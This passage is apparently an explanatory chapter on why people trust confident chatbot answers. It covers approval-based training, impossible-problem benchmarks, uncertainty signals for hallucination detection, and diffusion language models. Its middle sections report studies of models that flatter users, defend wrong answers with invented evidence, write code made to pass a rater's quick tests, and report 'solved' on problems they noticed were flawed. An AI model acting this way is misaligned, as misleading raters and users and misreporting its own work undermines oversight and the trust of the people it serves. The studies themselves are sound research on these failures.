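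Liao and Sundar explain this by the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines lack human intuition and judgment. The conversational style weakened that belief. Sundar also points out that a chatbot's answer seems tailor-made because it fits the user's exact question.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the participants saw a neutral version, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Laboratory studies often don't let participants look things up, but here everyone could question the chatbot further, click a web search button or open any other site.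 A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. The odds of accepting a wrong answer roughly doubled (an effect of 0.72 in log-odds), which raises an average participant's chance of accepting one from about 35% to 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to a fourfold increase (p = 0.03).

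The warm version raised agreement with correct answers by almost as much, 0.66, though this increase just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). This suggests that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it was right. Warmth had no significant effect on how often people got the questions right.

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports the opposite effect. Participants who took a difficult quiz with a polite chatbot were less susceptible to its false answers. But politeness is not the same as warmth, and "Amazing question!" is warm without being especially polite. The evidence that polished, conversational answers gain credibility is therefore stronger than the evidence about any one tone.

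### Who checks, and whether it helps

Yazan and colleagues found that checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether people checked an answer did not measurably depend on whether it was right, as one would expect if wrong answers look the same as right ones.

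People who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer about it. Those who knew more about how chatbots work were more likely to get the question right when the chatbot was wrong. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that people who knew more about AI models also seemed harder to sway politically.

Checking did not reliably help, as participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which several sources give partly right or conflicting answers, so web pages were likely to mislead people too. The chatbot linked to its sources, but these made up only 1% of the ordinary pages people opened. Citations can therefore make an answer look well supported to people who never follow them.

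Liao and Sundar tested ways of prompting people to check information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second had to click a verification button before continuing, a third could choose whether to click one, and a fourth had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice clicked.

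Part of that difference may come from who chose to click, since sceptical people are more likely to check. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so an intervention that simply made people distrust everything would have scored well.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people both genuine and hallucinated answers, with or without a warning. The warning made people rate the hallucinated answers as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of the genuine ones. So a warning can help people tell the two apart, at least when they are rating answers in a survey. Liao and Sundar's test used a less prominent icon, and its participants believed they were getting health advice.

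### Training that rewards approval

Developers post-train models on people's ratings, and raters can miss errors just as other readers do. If a rater accepts a false answer, training treats it as a good one. Suppose a model is right on 50% of questions, and raters accept all its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. They approve 65% of its answers. Raising its accuracy to 60% would lift approval to 72%. Keeping its accuracy at 50% but making its wrong answers convincing enough to fool raters half the time would lift approval to 75%, so training on approval would favour the second change.

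In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human-style ratings makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. They trained the models in the usual way, with no intention of making them deceptive, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. On questions about long passages and on programming problems, training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models were small and are now old, so the work is mainly of historical interest.

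Although nobody had rewarded deception, the trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. On the programming tasks, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests a rater was likely to run. The time limit made these faults easier to miss, since a rater with an hour could have run better tests.

More recent work has studied friendliness, which users like and companies deliberately add. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy theories. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The gap was widest when users expressed sadness. The researchers evaluated more than 400,000 responses, according to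 the Oxford Internet Institute.

The average effect of warmth training was smaller than the headline range of 10 to 30 percentage points. According to DESIblitz, an online magazine, the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, and warmth training added 7.43 points on average. The rises of 10 to 30 points must therefore come from only some tasks or situations. Even the average increase would nearly triple the errors on a task where the original model was wrong 4% of the time.

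In one example, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said they were and cited "overwhelming" evidence. The warm version said there were many differing opinions about them. A reader who already doubted the landings would find the second reply more pleasant, and nothing in its wording would suggest that the model had become less accurate. Models trained to sound colder were about as accurate as the originals, so the extra errors came from the warmth, not from retraining itself.

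The Oxford researchers changed the style on purpose and measured the errors that followed, so their experiment isolates one cause in a way that Wen and colleagues' could not. They did not use approval ratings, though, so connecting the two experiments requires assuming that raters prefer warm replies. That is likely, but the Oxford experiment did not test it.

### Impossible problems reported as solved

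A reply can also mislead even when it contains its own correction, because people and programs often read only the conclusion. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, using 14 models and 30 pairs of mechanics problems in late September 2026. Each pair had a valid problem and a copy with one number or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. Two independent calculation methods confirmed every answer. The prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

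One pair concerns a beam that rests on a bed of supports that can push up on it but can't pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end of the beam lifts about 3.49 millimetres off the bed. In the valid version, a gauge reading at that end agrees with this. In the flawed version, the reading puts the end 2.84 millimetres *below* its starting position. Four models responded in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra wrote that the reading contradicted the calculation and reported "cannot solve".
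- Claude Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the reading, gave the answer for a beam that lifts, and reported "solved".
- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed on the bed, and reported "solved".
- Claude Haiku 4.5 built its whole calculation on the impossible reading, and reported "solved".

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". An engineer who read the whole reply would see the flaw, but a program that read only the status would miss it. In five of the 11 cases, the model mentioned its correction only in the prose, outside the structured part of the answer that a program would probably use.

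Older models failed in ways that a reader would find harder to catch. Sonnet 5 rejected only 3 of the 30 flawed problems. In 14 others it made the check that should have exposed the flaw, but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 rejected 7. It stated the flaw in 8 of its other replies, but 5 of those still gave figures for a state that can't exist, such as the stress left in a beam by a load that would have made it collapse.

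Models that solved more valid problems tended to reject more flawed ones, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 valid problems in a separate set and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

Yang and Wang then retested four models with a different form. In place of "cannot solve", it offered the status "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason:

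| Model | Flawed problems rejected, old form | Flawed problems rejected, new form | Valid problems solved, old form | Valid problems solved, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

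The new form nearly eliminated the missed flaws, which means much of the failure came from how the models reported their work. But three of the models solved fewer valid problems with it, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems. The form changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the word "flawed" helped or whether the request for a defect made the models look harder for one.

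The results were less stable than the table suggests. On the old form, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, then rejected 12 about a day later with the same prompt. Yang and Wang could not determine whether the company had changed the model or its results vary that much. Eight of the recent models' 12 misses came from the beam on a bed, where it is natural for an engineer to ignore a faulty gauge. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether each reply stated the flaw, although numerical checks confirmed which replies had solved a corrected problem.

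The pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models learn to produce an answer because tests give credit only for answers. Yang and Wang mention this explanation but did not design their experiment to test it.

### Signals that a reader does not see

An answer may sound certain even when the probabilities behind it show doubt. The simplest measure of that doubt is the probability of each token. In the breakfast example, the model gave "toast" 63.6%, "eggs" 23.4% and three other words the rest, so it was unsure. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.4 bits, whereas it would be close to zero after "The capital of France is".

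Token entropy combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one answer but spread it across several ways to begin, such as "Paris", "The" or "It's", so high entropy on those tokens doesn't show uncertainty about the fact. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration and found that post-training also distorts the probabilities.

One way around this is to have the program sample several answers to the same question, say ten, and check whether they agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It groups answers that imply each other and calculates the entropy of the groups. Ten phrasings of one fact give 0 bits. Six answers with one meaning and four with another give 0.97. Ten different birthdays for the same person give 3.3, which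 is a good reason to doubt all of them.

The drawback is that the model has to answer the question many times. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, try to get the same information from one answer. Their method first collects answers that a judge has marked as free of hallucination and records the entropy of every token in them. This reference set shows how uncertain the model normally is when it is right.

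For a new answer, the program calculates the average entropy of the answer's tokens and the highest entropy of any single token. It then finds the share of reference tokens with an entropy at or below each number, multiplies the two shares and takes the square root. If those shares are 80% for the average and 99% for the maximum, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89, close to the upper limit of 1, and the program flags the answer. The maximum matters because an invented name may cause a single spike of uncertainty in an otherwise predictable sentence. Chakrabarti found such a spike at the first false claim in a biography, followed by a rapid fall.

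Villani and colleagues tested the method on ten models and eight sets of questions. It did better than the other methods that use a single answer and no access to the model's internals, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that compare several answers. When no judge is available, the program can build its reference set from unchecked answers, as long as few of them are hallucinations. All the models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4.1, were old by late 2026, and the answers were at most 256 tokens long. It is still unknown whether the method works as well on a reasoning model's long output.

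### Errors a model makes every time

All these signals depend on the model being less certain when it is wrong. Villani and colleagues prove that their score separates right answers from hallucinations almost perfectly as answers get longer, but they assume a cutoff above the typical entropy of a right answer and below that of a wrong one. No such cutoff exists if the model is equally certain when it is right and when it is wrong.

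Agreement between answers fails in the same way. The chance that five independent samples all repeat a particular wrong answer depends on how strongly the model favours it:

| Probability the model gives to the wrong answer | Chance that all five samples agree on it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

Flagging questions whose sampled answers disagree catches nearly all the errors in the first row and almost none in the last. A stricter check doesn't help with the last row, because a correct answer with a probability of 99% gives the same pattern. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and they exclude systematic errors from its scope.

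Earlier sections described several sources of systematic errors, including myths that the training text repeats, limited memory and early commitment to a wrong approach.

Each signal is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so it can show only where the model is unsure. Catching a confident, repeated error requires an outside source, such as a document, a calculation or a person who knows the subject. A second model is a weaker check because models from different companies often give similar answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but the gain was clear only on questions where the first chatbot was right. Where it was wrong, consulting another AI made no significant difference.

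## Models that fill in text in any order

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) argue in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that many weaknesses of language models, including poor planning and errors that build up, follow from next-token prediction. Models that write in a different order provide a test of this claim, because if they have the same weakness, writing from left to right cannot be its only cause.

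Most such models are *diffusion language models*. The name comes from image generators that start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a picture. Text models usually use hidden tokens in place of noise.

### From masked prediction to writing

BERT trained on texts with about 15% of their tokens hidden, which did not prepare it to start from a blank page. *Masked diffusion* trains a network on every degree of hiding. For each training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network has no causal mask, so it predicts the hidden tokens from everything still visible on both sides. Its loss is

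L = (1/t) × (sum of the log losses on the hidden tokens)

Dividing by t makes up for the tokens left out of the sum. In a 1,000-token text with t = 0.1, about 100 tokens contribute to the sum, each with ten times its normal weight. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Diffusion Models* that the average of L is never lower than the model's log loss on the whole text. Training that lowers L therefore pushes the model towards the distribution of real text, as next-token training does.

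To write L tokens in T steps, the program starts with every token of the reply hidden:

```
text = prompt + L hidden tokens
for step = 1 to T
    probabilities = model(text)      (for every hidden position)
    guesses = choose(probabilities)  (one token for each)
    keep the most confident guesses, so that
        L × step / T positions are now filled
    hide the other guesses again
```

With eight hidden tokens and four steps, the program fills two positions per step, choosing those anywhere in the reply where the model's predicted token has the highest probability. The program has to fix the number of positions in advance, but the model can write a shorter reply by filling the leftover positions with the stop token.

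The one-token loop runs the network once per token, whereas this program can use far fewer runs. Each run takes more arithmetic, though, because a model that reads in both directions can't use the KV cache. *Reviser* (2026) estimates that a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters needs 62 times as much arithmetic as a similar autoregressive model to write 128 tokens in 64 steps, and 124 times as much in 128 steps. The diffusion model can still be faster for a single user, because with fewer runs it reads the parameters from memory fewer times.

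### New York and Los Angeles

Suppose the last two words of "She moved to ___ ___" should be "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with probability 0.5. A perfect masked model gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. If the program fills both gaps in one step, it chooses each word independently, so all four combinations have probability 0.25, and half the time the result is "New Angeles" or "Los York".

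Filling the gaps one at a time helps, but more training would not. Once "York" is in place, the model gives "New" a probability of 1. A masked model that fills one position per step is an autoregressive model whose order can vary, and it needs as many runs as the one-token loop.

Using an intermediate number of steps makes mixed pairs rarer. If each position is equally likely to be filled at any of T steps, the two gaps fall in the same step with probability 1/T, and half of those cases produce a mixed pair:

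| Steps | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.8% |

Halving the errors requires running the model twice as many times. Filling the most confident positions first can do better, because the two uncertain gaps wait while the model fills in the rest of the text. A later mention of Hollywood might then settle which words belong in them. But if nothing does, both gaps may be left for the last step.

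Hiding the weaker guesses again, called *re-masking*, helps when it hides one word of the pair and keeps the other. In the basic method, the program can re-mask only guesses from the current step. According to *LLaDA-V* (2025), tokens that the program has already kept stay unchanged, so "New Angeles" becomes permanent if it keeps both words in one step. Some newer samplers also hide tokens from earlier steps. With "Angeles" hidden again and "New" visible, the model would write "York", but this would take another run of the model.

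### LLaDA

Nie and colleagues built LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, to test whether this method works at the scale of an ordinary language model. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and replies. They compared it with Llama 3 8B, an autoregressive model that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Test (pretrained models) | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B |
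|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| MBPP, programming | 38.2 | 47.4 |
| CMMLU, knowledge in Chinese | 69.9 | 50.7 |

LLaDA scored higher than Llama 3 on 8 of 15 tests. Much of the difference on individual tests probably comes from the training text, since LLaDA's lead was largest in Chinese and mathematics. Qwen2.5 7B, another autoregressive model, beat LLaDA on nearly every test they shared, but it was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Nie and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller autoregressive models on LLaDA's own data. Across six tasks, the two kinds of model improved at about the same rate with more training. After post-training, LLaDA fell well behind Llama 3 at programming (34.2 against 57.6 on MBPP), although Llama 3's post-training included reinforcement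 learning, which rewards good answers, and LLaDA's did not.

The other experiment tested the direction of learning. Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, gave each model one line from a pair, and asked for the line before or after it.

| Model | Previous line | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 82.7 |

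LLaDA's backward score is within about six points of its forward score, while the autoregressive models score 38 and 48 points lower backward than forward. LLaDA beats Qwen in the backward direction by some 22 poems, which could partly be chance. The small gap between LLaDA's two scores is the more convincing result, but it is small mostly because LLaDA does much worse than the autoregressive models in the forward direction.

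### Blocks in order

Developers now mostly combine left-to-right writing with filling in text in any order. In *block diffusion*, the program writes the reply in blocks from left to right and fills in each block over several steps. Finished blocks don't change, so the program can reuse their KV cache. It can also keep adding blocks, so the reply's length doesn't have to be set in advance.

Google released a large open model of this kind, DiffusionGemma, on 10 June 2026. Its developers converted it from the autoregressive model Gemma 4 26B, using less than 10% as many training tokens as the original model. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it fills in text in blocks of 256 tokens, with about 12 steps per block.

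DiffusionGemma starts each block with 256 words drawn at random from the vocabulary, rather than with hidden tokens. The network is trained to recover text in which random words have replaced some of the real ones. Since any word might be noise, it predicts every position again at every step, so it can still change "New Angeles" to "New York" at a later step.

The program also prevents many mixed pairs. At each step it ranks the positions by entropy, accepts the most certain ones until their total entropy passes 0.1, and replaces everything else with fresh random words. Each word in the city pair has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms, so accepting "New" is enough to pass the limit. The program leaves the second word for the next step, when the network can take "New" into account.

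*Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026) describes TiDAR, another hybrid, which drafts text by diffusion and then checks the draft autoregressively, much like speculative decoding.

Block size involves a trade-off, which Mann, Fhima and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Block Boundaries*, measured on DiffusionGemma with eight sets of questions:

| Tokens per block | Tokens per second | Average accuracy |
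|---|---|---|
| 128 | 85 | 85.3% |
| 256 (standard) | 121 | 84.6% |
| 384 | 143 | 80.2% |
| 512 | 149 | 78.2% |

Doubling the standard block size raises speed by less than a quarter and lowers accuracy by more than six points. The model was trained on blocks of 256 tokens, which may explain part of the loss. Mann and colleagues instead sped up generation by overlapping the blocks. The last few tokens of a block take many steps, so their program starts on the next block while it finishes the current one. With this method, three models ran 11.5% to 14.5% faster, with almost no change in average accuracy.

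Even within a block, these models tend to fill in text from left to right. Mann and colleagues measured how closely the order of filling followed the order of reading, on a scale where 1 means strictly left to right and 0 means no relation. DiffusionGemma's median was 0.76 on programming problems and 0.84 on science questions. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) also found a partial left-to-right tendency, except in structured data such as JSON, where position made little difference.

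*Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) found that models solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K more accurately when they fill in text in a stricter order. Accepting tokens only next to the finished text beat accepting confident tokens anywhere by 3 to 46 points, depending on the model. Accepting several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. So on these problems, writing a result before the working to its left did much more harm than writing several tokens at once. Left-to-right order, which critics blame for weak reasoning, seems to help reasoning here.

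### Speed and quality in late 2026

Google's report allows an unusually direct comparison, because DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same parameters. These results are from tests with reasoning switched on:

| | Gemma 4 26B, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, contest mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
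| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

The speed in the first column includes speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma was almost five times as fast, but the same parameters scored higher on 19 of 20 benchmarks when used to generate one token at a time. The difference in scores is large on contest mathematics and very small on easy problems.

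The comparison doesn't show that diffusion must be worse. DiffusionGemma's developers trained it to finish in few steps and acknowledge that this lowers quality. The model also writes in blocks and gives shorter answers, averaging about 4,000 tokens against 5,200, which leaves less room for reasoning. In the same report, Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception, scored 91.7 on AIME and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, both higher than Gemma 4's scores, while generating about 600 tokens per second.

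DiffusionGemma's speed advantage shrinks as more people share the hardware. A single request leaves most of the processor idle, so a step that processes 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a single-token step. With many requests, the processor is already busy, and the extra arithmetic adds more time. At around 32 simultaneous users, the autoregressive Gemma 4 begins to produce more text in total.

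Independent tests support Google's accuracy figures for DiffusionGemma. Mann and colleagues, at the Technion and Amazon, measured 95.8% on GSM8K and 73.7% on GPQA Diamond. Their average speed was only 119 tokens per second, but they used older processors and general-purpose software, so it is not comparable with Google's speed. For a rival, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a much larger descendant of LLaDA, Google reports 45.0% on GSM8K, while Mann and colleagues measured 94.0%. Google ran that model in a mode it labels "S", and different settings may explain the gap.

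Settings affect both the speed and the accuracy of these models. LLaDA 2.1 Mini accepts a token when its confidence passes a threshold. When Mann and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3, the model ran 9% faster, but its average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 55.6%. A reported speed is therefore of little use without the accuracy at the same setting.

The largest diffusion model described so far is Mercury 3, which Inception released in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, writes 1,068 tokens per second, and matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times as fast. Those two are the fast, cheap models in their families, a tier below the leading companies' strongest models. Most language models still write one token at a time.

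Researchers also still train masked diffusion models from scratch. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a successor to LLaDA that is the same size but was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about five times as many as LLaDA was. Continuous diffusion models work more like image generators, adding noise to the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Dieleman's *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) describes renewed interest in this approach after several quiet years. *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a continuous model with 1.7 billion parameters did better on four of six tests than one that adds noise to the tokens themselves.

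### Repetition

Diffusion models get stuck in loops too. After the first stage of DiffusionGemma's conversion, with a limit of 48 steps per block, the model often began its answer to a science question with sound reasoning and then kept repeating the same tokens. The loop made its predictions more certain, as happens in autoregressive models, and the program treated that certainty as a sign that the block was finished. A second stage of training removed most of the loops, but the report still lists occasional repetition, such as "the the the", as a known fault.

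The developers attribute the repetition to the small number of steps, though that may not be the full explanation. Models that don't write one token at a time can also repeat themselves.

### Early choices

If a model that writes one token at a time is asked how many words its reply will contain, it has to give the number before it has written the rest. Wyatt and colleagues use this example to show the problem with choices that a model can't revise. Diffusion can remove that problem within a block.

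Google's report illustrates this with the sum 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², which equals −25. The prompt asked for the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Gemma 4, with its reasoning mode off, wrote −1, worked through the sum correctly and then added a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first. As it developed the working later in the block, it changed its answer to −15 and then to −25, and the reader saw only −25. An autoregressive model can get the same result by reasoning before it answers, as reasoning models do.

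The models rarely change a token once the program has accepted it. On a set of programming problems, Mann and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma later changed 633 of 237,496 accepted tokens, or 0.27%, and LLaDA 2.1 Mini changed 2.8%. The rates may be low because few accepted tokens were wrong or because the models seldom detected the errors, and the counts don't show which. The answer −1 might not be an example of such a change, since a guess can change freely until the program accepts it.

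The model also cannot revise a block once it is finished. If a 4,000-token answer is split into 16 blocks, a mistake left in the first block stays there, and the model can only correct it in later text, as an autoregressive model would. Pure masked diffusion with the basic sampler cannot revise at all, so its early choices are as final as those of the one-token loop, though it makes them in a different order.

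Seeing both sides of a gap should help a model solve puzzles in which every part constrains the others. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles at first. After further training on them, it solved more than 80%, in about 11 steps instead of 41. Writing in any order may have made Sudoku easier to learn, but the model still needed the training, and the DiffusionGemma report gives no score for an autoregressive model trained the same way.

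### Direction of learning

The order of prediction in training clearly matters here. Masked training often hides the first line of a couplet and leaves the second visible, so the model is trained to predict the first line from the second as well as the second from the first. Next-token training never does this, which is the usual explanation of the reversal curse, and LLaDA's results on the poems fit that explanation. Masked training may make a model worse in the forward direction, where LLaDA was 27 points behind Qwen, though Qwen had also trained on about eight times as much text.

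The benefit comes from training, so a model that writes in blocks won't necessarily have it. DiffusionGemma acquired most of its knowledge as an autoregressive model, and its conversion was short. It may well still recall facts better in one direction, but the report includes no test of this.

### False statements

Writing in a different order should not stop a model from inventing facts, because the is-it-valid bound doesn't depend on the order. A birthday that appears once in the training text is as hard to guess from the words on both sides of it as from only the words before it.

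Few measurements compare models that fill in text in any order with autoregressive models. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, LLaDA scored 46.4 and Llama 3 8B scored 44.0, while other autoregressive models of similar size ranged from 39.0 to 56.4. Training text and method within one family thus made more difference than the choice between families.

*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* found that DiffusionGemma's confidence in its tokens when it accepted them predicted whether its mathematics was right, but not whether the facts it recalled were.
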